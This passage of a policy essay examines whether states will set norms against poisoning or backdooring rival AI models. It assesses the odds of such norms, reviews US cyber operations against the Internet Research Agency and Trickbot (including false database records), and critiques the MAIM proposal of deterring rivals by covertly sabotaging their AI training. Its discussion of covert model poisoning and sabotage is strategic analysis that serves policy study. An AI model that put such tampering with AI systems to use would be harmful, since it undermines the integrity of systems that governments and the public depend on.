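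Governments may have kept quiet because they have not yet had to respond to a public case, or because they want to keep the option of poisoning other states' models. The first public case should help to show which reason matters more. If the victim state condemns the altering of a model in itself, even where little harm followed, governments were probably quiet because they had no case to respond to. If it objects only to the scale or damage, as the US Treasury did over SolarWinds, it probably wants to keep the option of running such operations itself.

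### How likely each form is

The estimates below run to the end of 2030, roughly when the Global Mechanism's first five-year cycle ends with a review conference. They are rough judgements, and their ranking matters more than the exact figures.

| Form | What would count | Chance by end of 2030 | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A binding ban on altering other states' AI models or training data | Under 1% | A disaster that investigators trace to poisoning | Continued deadlock over binding rules of any kind |
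| UN norm | A new voluntary norm that tells states not to corrupt AI models or their data | 5% | The United States drops its objection to detailed talks on AI | A member blocks AI as a topic for the thematic groups |
| US–China understanding | A public promise by both not to tamper with at least one class of models | 5% | New talks on AI and nuclear command | Sanctions and countermeasures over distillation |
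| American declaration | A statement that poisoning is unacceptable, in terms that set it apart from spying | 20% | A confirmed break-in that altered a model the government uses | A leak showing that the United States poisons foreign models |
| Line inferred from responses | At least two public responses to poisoning that are clearly harsher than those to comparable spying | 10% | Joint accusations by allies that cite the altered data | Victims who remove backdoors quietly |

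A treaty is the least likely outcome because UN members still disagree about whether they need any binding rules on cyber operations. Russia first proposed a binding agreement in 1998, and Lewis thinks one is even less attainable now than it was then.

UN members have added nothing to the 11 norms of 2015, and both additions that states proposed in the last working group, on access to technology and on countermeasures, failed. Given that record, suppose the chance of any new norm is 5% a year, or about 19% over four years. If a new norm had a one-in-four chance of being about poisoning, the chance of a UN norm on poisoning in that period would be just under 5%. Lewis has suggested a norm against planting malware in other countries' infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption. If states adopted it, they could fairly easily extend it to backdoors in models, but he sees no room for any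 new UN norm in the current political climate.

A weaker UN result is more likely, at perhaps 25%. EU Cyber Direct thinks members could plausibly agree on how the existing norms apply to particular threats, such as ransomware. They might add a sentence applying the supply-chain norm to AI models. This would give the danger more official recognition without requiring any state to call its own hidden functions harmful.

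An understanding between the United States and China would matter more than a UN norm, because it would bind the two countries with the most to gain from poisoning each other. It would probably have to start with nuclear command, where both would suffer from a mistake. An understanding would be more likely if the two governments returned to the subject of their 2024 statement and named the systems it covers. A public accusation that either had already tampered with such a system could make one more or less likely, since it would destroy trust but also show why a rule was needed.

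A declaration is the easiest form because one government can make it alone. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other countries later made the same promise. That promise was unusually easy to check because radars can track the debris from such a test, while a government that gave up poisoning would have no evidence to show that it had. An American declaration is therefore more likely to condemn poisoning by others than to renounce it. A smaller country will probably name poisoning in its legal position before 2030, which would help lawyers but tell Russia or China little about the consequences of doing it.

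For a line to emerge from responses alone, two things would have to happen. There is perhaps a 30% chance that two or more cases of poisoning by break-in become public by the end of 2030 with a state named as the culprit. If they do, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the responses are consistent enough for outsiders to see a pattern. The chance of both is therefore about 10%.

A single dramatic case could produce both a declaration and a pattern of responses, so the chance that at least one of the five outcomes occurs is about 30%, somewhat less than the sum of their separate probabilities.

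### A definition that stays secret

Whyte wrote about strategists rather than diplomats, and strategists can tighten a definition without announcing it. American law already contains a rough version of the distinction he wanted, because its definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Copying a foreign model and corrupting it may therefore need different kinds of approval, even if the same team does both through the same break-in. The separation is incomplete because in 2018 Congress classified clandestine military operations in networks as traditional military activity, which doesn't need a formal presidential finding.

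The US or Chinese government may already have internal rules that mention AI models specifically, such as a requirement that a senior official approve any change to a rival's training data. Such rules would fulfil a narrow reading of Whyte's forecast and might prevent some reckless operations. But if rivals never see the rules, they can't use them to learn where the limits are.

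## Whether a threatened rule set leads to assertive action, and whether that restores stability

A state can retaliate against an operation it dislikes without first defining what was wrong with it. In his fifth step, Whyte predicts that states will act assertively to stabilise the competition if they come to doubt that the rules hold. A state might instead act out of revenge or to gain an advantage, so assertive action alone does not show the motive. Since 2018 the United States has acted assertively several times, though never publicly over poisoned AI. Its aims were usually narrower than stability, and the measurable effects lasted days or weeks.

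### Friction and feedback

Whyte took the mechanism from Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who helped set up the first American cyber command in 1998. A feedback loop exists when the result of an action affects the next round of the same activity. Under persistent engagement, for example, American operators might wreck a rival's servers. If the rival then does less, the feedback is negative, which is the desired result. If it hits back harder, the feedback is positive and the two sides may enter a spiral of escalation. Healey and Jenkins (2019), in *Rough and Ready*, call those who expect the calming effect "hawks" and those who fear the spiral "owls".

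Two further ideas come from control theory, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, define gain as the ratio of the response to the stimulus, and lag as the time before the response becomes noticeable. Suppose a rival runs 100 operations a year. If each round of friction leads it to run 80% as many as before, it runs about 33 a year after five rounds. At 120%, it runs about 249. Lag makes it hard to tell which is happening, and a backdoor that takes months to find would make the lag unusually long.

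Whyte thought AI would make the spiral more likely, because lost servers and tools would be cheaper to rebuild. The Americans would then have to strike harder to have any effect, and the adversary might strike harder too. A state might even welcome a mild spiral, because its defensive AI could learn from each exchange. It could also display tactics it doesn't intend to use later, so that the other side's AI learns to expect the wrong ones.

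Whyte also advised planners not to automate persistent engagement, because he worried that programs that strike back at intruders could set one another off. Something similar may have happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points in 36 minutes and soon recovered. Researchers have not agreed on the cause, but the usual explanation is that automated selling programs triggered one another.

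His point about rebuilding is plausible, but AI can also make an adversary's new servers easier to find. Healey and Singh note that it could also calm things down by producing safer software and spotting attacks sooner. They don't think anyone can yet say which effect will be larger.

### Two days offline in St Petersburg

On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2018, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose employees had posed as Americans on social media to stir up quarrels before the 2016 election. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019), the company stayed offline during the voting and for "a day or so afterward", while officials counted the votes. Its staff complained to their system administrators. Since October, American operatives had also been messaging the company's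 trolls and Russian military hackers to tell them that their real names were known. Some managers were worried enough to start looking for a leaker.

Cyber Command's operation against the Internet Research Agency was clearly assertive action over conduct that Washington considered out of bounds, but its motive is less certain. One defence official spoke of causing a little friction and confusion, and of showing what the United States could do. Another said the Americans were just pushing back as their adversary had done for years. Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, argued that the operation was not meant to deter Russia, bargain with it or reach a shared understanding. It denied Russia the use of one tool for about two days. If Buchanan is right, the United States was protecting an election rather than trying to stabilise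 the wider competition.

It is also unclear how much the operation achieved. Buchanan offers possible reasons for Russia's relative quiet in 2018: Cyber Command may have stopped the one operation Russia had planned, it may have stopped several, some of them still secret, or Russia may have chosen to wait for the 2020 presidential election. Public evidence is not enough to tell which is right. An analyst quoted in ABC7's *US disrupted alleged Russian trolls' internet access during midterms* (2019) saw no dramatic drop in online propaganda on election day, but was tracking other accounts as well as the company's.

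American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin had authorised another influence campaign in 2020, but they did not see the persistent attempts to get into election systems that they had seen in 2016. Russia may therefore have become more careful about tampering while continuing its propaganda, even though the 2018 operation had targeted the propaganda.

### False records in a criminal database

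Trickbot was a network of more than a million hijacked computers, which Russian-speaking criminals used to spread ransomware. On 22 September 2020, someone with inside access sent the computers false settings that directed each one to itself instead of its controller, so they stopped receiving orders. Four US officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was responsible (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). They described the operation as a way to distract the gang for a while, and the Post suggested that the aim was to protect the coming election.

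The gang's messages, which a Ukrainian researcher leaked in 2022, show how well the attackers understood their target. The hijacked computers accepted new settings only if they had a higher version number than the old ones. The attackers had used the highest possible number, so the gang could not send out a correction. "I don't know how to get them back", one of its leaders wrote, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

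The attackers also reportedly put millions of bogus records about new victims into Trickbot's database. The claim came from one security researcher, Alex Holden. Intel 471 could not verify it and noted in *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) that the effect would depend on whether the gang could filter out the false entries. The gang searched this database for victims worth extorting, so the false records were meant to waste its time or mislead it. No AI model is known to have been involved, but the method is the same as poisoning data that a model consults. If Cyber Command was responsible, the United States used data corruption to enforce limits on others, and it would find it awkward to draft a general statement against the practice.

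Accounts of how long the damage lasted seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things. Intel 471 found that the control servers were sending proper settings again later the same day. By then the gang had probably lost thousands of hijacked computers, and the attackers struck again on 1 October. The leaked messages indicate that the gang took several weeks to rebuild and to infect tens of thousands of new machines. An analyst quoted in The Record's *TrickBot Operators Show Signs of Pivoting After Takedown Attempt* said the gang had lost its access to existing infections. But Holden pointed out that it still had passwords and financial data from more than 2.7 million systems, which it could use to keep extorting people.

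Microsoft began a separate operation on 12 October, using court orders. Its *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. The gang had tried to add 59 new servers in that time, and Microsoft had disabled all but one, some within three hours of finding them. The security firm Proofpoint also saw a decline. According to Dark Reading, Trickbot had at least 37 control servers in early September and about a dozen by early October, and its spam campaigns shrank from 4,000 or 5,000 messages each to about 1,000.

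The Trickbot case supports part of Whyte's argument about rebuilding. The gang replaced its losses within weeks using the methods of 2020, and better AI would presumably have made this faster. But Microsoft had only promised to disrupt Trickbot around the election, and a few weeks was enough for that. Friction can therefore protect an event on a particular date even if it doesn't change an adversary's long-term behaviour.

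There were also signs of positive feedback. Holden reported that gang members talked about recouping their losses by raising ransom demands from about 10% of a victim's annual revenue to 100% or more. By late October their network of infected systems included 428 American medical facilities, and a manager wrote that attacking them would cause panic. Ransomware hit at least a dozen healthcare organisations that week, which was not much worse than usual. The messages KrebsOnSecurity quotes suggest opportunism rather than revenge, so this was not clearly a spiral, but the operation had not made the gang more restrained.

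### Measuring the strategy as a whole

Healey and Jenkins suggested three rough ways to find out whether persistent engagement was calming adversaries. The government could count serious incidents using its existing five-level scale, count incidents resembling the theft of personnel files from OPM, or track one adversary's pursuit of one goal, such as Chinese hacking after the 2015 agreement.

Healey and Jenkins took the OPM example from John Bolton, then national security adviser, who had named that theft as the kind of incident the new policy should deter. So a senior official was defining success by an espionage case, which counts against Whyte's first step. They added that because the strategy's supporters promised so much, anything short of a sharp fall in such incidents would count against it. SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon both came later, so the strategy has done badly on this test.

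The test can't show that the strategy made things worse, though. Serious incidents are rare enough that one or two can change the trend, many stay secret, and new technology can change the numbers regardless of what governments do. Nobody can observe the operations an adversary decided against, a problem that an article in War on the Rocks describes for deterrence generally. Healey and Caudill (2020) expected the strategy to bring smaller gains than its supporters hoped and to risk encouraging attacks. The record since then fits the first prediction better than the second.

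### Do cyber operations lead to war?

There is little sign so far of the spiral into military force that the owls fear most. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) draws on a dataset of 272 publicly documented operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, which rarely escalated and rarely won major concessions. Healey and Jervis (2020) found at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities reduce international crises as that they cause or intensify them. The main public case they found of a physical response to hacking was Israel's 2019 strike on a building used by Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and the building was empty because the Israelis had given a warning.

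Some researchers go further, arguing that cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a less dangerous option than bombing. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, while Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems. American officials later said the operation had wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp" from a crisis.

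The experiments behind this view don't fully justify the confidence with which it is stated. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time. Their choices seemed to depend on what kind of government they were dealing with. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, objected that this line of research had not been designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis, so the claims about calming are extrapolations. The objection is fair, although the Institute has close ties to the strategy that Valeriano and Jensen had criticised.

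The largest wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), involved 580 players from governments, armed forces, industry and universities. They played in 115 teams, each responding to a nuclear crisis in which its side might have a weakness in its nuclear command network, or a way to exploit the other side's. In the first scenario about a third of the teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used nuclear weapons, though a few teams used them in the second. Fear of a weakness in their own network gave players no immediate reason to strike first. Confidence that they could disable the enemy's network was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

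This result is reassuring for a victim that suspects poisoning and worrying for a poisoner that trusts its own backdoor. But the game could not have produced a spiral, because a spiral needs an opponent who reacts. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* describes the game as one-sided, with two separate moves and nobody to decide what the players' actions had achieved.

Healey and Singh reconcile much of this evidence by separating conflict within computer networks from conflict outside them. Within networks, states have built more cyber commands and fought harder over time, which is positive feedback. Fear of war has so far kept the fighting from spreading beyond networks, but they warn that this may not last. The first finding matters more for Whyte's argument, because he expected assertive action to stabilise competition within networks, and that competition has kept intensifying.

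None of these studies tests the covert corruption of AI. The incident data leave out undiscovered operations, and the surveys and games cover other kinds of cyber operation. The closest work, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), is theoretical. It argues that attacks which exploit trust in data to degrade decisions carry the greatest risk of escalation, more than attacks that exploit a network's complexity. A commander would know if a data feed were missing but may unknowingly act on a poisoned one. A useful experiment would be to tell players halfway through a crisis that their warning model might be corrupt, and let a live opponent respond.

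### The American posture in 2025 and 2026

The United States has become more openly offensive in cyberspace since the start of Trump's second term. Before taking office, Mike Waltz, his first national security adviser, had called for such a shift, with harsher consequences for those who stole American data, spied on the country or planted "cyber time bombs" in its infrastructure. In 2025 Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official at the National Security Council, said he wanted to remove the stigma from offensive operations and argued that failing to respond could also lead to escalation. In July that year Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific part of a budget law. The first aim of the White House's March 2026 national cyber strategy was to shape adversaries' behaviour.

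These reasons are close to what Whyte predicted, since officials argued that adversaries had stopped respecting limits and that only action would restore those limits. But Whyte expected the threat of poisoning to prompt this response, whereas Waltz was complaining about spying and pre-positioning, which he listed without distinguishing between them. A government can apparently become more assertive without defining more exactly what it forbids.

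The assertiveness has also been selective. In early 2025 several news organisations reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had paused offensive cyber operations against Russia during talks over Ukraine, but the Pentagon denied this. In December the Financial Times reported that the US government had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to protect a trade truce. Officials may therefore put other goals first even when they believe a rival has broken the rules.

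Critics think the new posture erodes the norms it is supposed to defend. Venezuela is the hardest case for its supporters. When American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. If that expertise included a cyber attack, the United States did to Venezuela's power grid roughly what it accuses Volt Typhoon of preparing to do to its own. The United States can reply that it acted during a military operation, but China could say the same in a war over Taiwan.

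A slower danger is that other states may imitate assertive action. Healey and Singh note that dozens of countries now have cyber commands, which have to justify their budgets partly by running operations. Whyte himself expected outrage if the United States systematically subverted other countries' algorithms for its own security, and thought this would damage its claim to lead a liberal world order.

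Supporters answer, much as Nakasone did in 2018, that restraint had already failed. This is a reasonable defence of operations against the servers an attack comes from, such as the one against the Internet Research Agency. The argument is much weaker for operations that affect civilians, because rivals can copy them and cite the American example.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Whyte treats the subversion of AI as a threat to stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), a prominent proposal, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that states can keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured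 destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it might gain weapons nobody could resist if no other state had it, or could endanger everyone by losing control of it. They expect rivals, who have reason to fear both outcomes, to stop the project if they can.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think a bid for dominance would be fairly easy to stop. Spies can learn about a project by breaking into employees' phones or workplace messages. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. If every state knows all this, none should expect to finish a bid for dominance, so none should start. They think this situation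 already exists, and that states need only recognise it, not sign a treaty.

They set out an escalation ladder, which runs from the mildest measures to the most severe:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, entering staff devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyber attacks on data centres or their power plants |
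| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Poisoning belongs on the second rung of the escalation ladder described by Hendrycks and colleagues. They mention insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and hackers who covertly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. They want states to get better at such sabotage because it is less dangerous than bombing.

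The ladder places ordinary espionage below sabotage, much as Whyte wanted, but it puts stealing weights on the same rung as corrupting them. This makes sense if the fear is a shift in power, since stealing a model can end a rival's lead as surely as ruining it. Smeets put the OPM theft at the top of his list of intolerable acts for the same reason. A state that adopted MAIM would also need an exception to any rule against altering models. A rule that protects only models which governments and essential services already rely on might allow such an attack, because the target would still be in training.

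### Objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that MAIM would require states to judge a rival's progress from signs such as its chips and data centres, which can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many observers by getting strong results with modest resources. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one.

Even with good intelligence, states would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The same chips and models may both serve ordinary customers and train a successor. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation without human help. Schelling might have approved of drawing the line there, because it marks a difference of kind, but human involvement can shrink so gradually that nobody can say when it ended. If progress then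 became very fast, a rival that waited for proof could act too late. It would be safer for the rival to strike early, which makes mistakes more likely.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also doubted in March 2025 that the arrangement would be stable. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state avoids retaliation by not attacking, whereas under MAIM it would have to stop developing, on its own territory, a technology it also wants for its economy. Its rival would have to attack first to enforce the rule. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish threatening projects from everyday services.

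Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or perfectly clear thresholds, and that the alternatives are worse. The Cold War supports their first point, since neither side knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But a nuclear attack, which both sides most wanted to prevent, would have been unmistakable, while an AI training run that has crossed a dangerous threshold looks from outside like any other.

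Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also value covert methods, because training is unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But covert poisoning that looks like bad luck can't deter the developer. It may delay the project, but the developer will fix the apparent fault and try again. A state that knows its rivals are ready to sabotage it may also blame them for failures that really were bad luck, and retaliate. A saboteur could reduce both problems by privately admitting what it had done, but it would lose its cover.

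Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as their model of covert sabotage, is the closest there has been to a test of this. It probably forced Iran to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran did not give up enrichment and later installed thousands more. From 2011 Iranian hackers flooded American banks with traffic, which many analysts read as retaliation for Stuxnet and for sanctions. No war followed, and the delay may have helped diplomats reach the 2015 nuclear agreement, which let inspectors count Iran's centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise see MAIM as a way to gain time for verification. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, but both sides would first have to trust that nobody had poisoned the inspectors.
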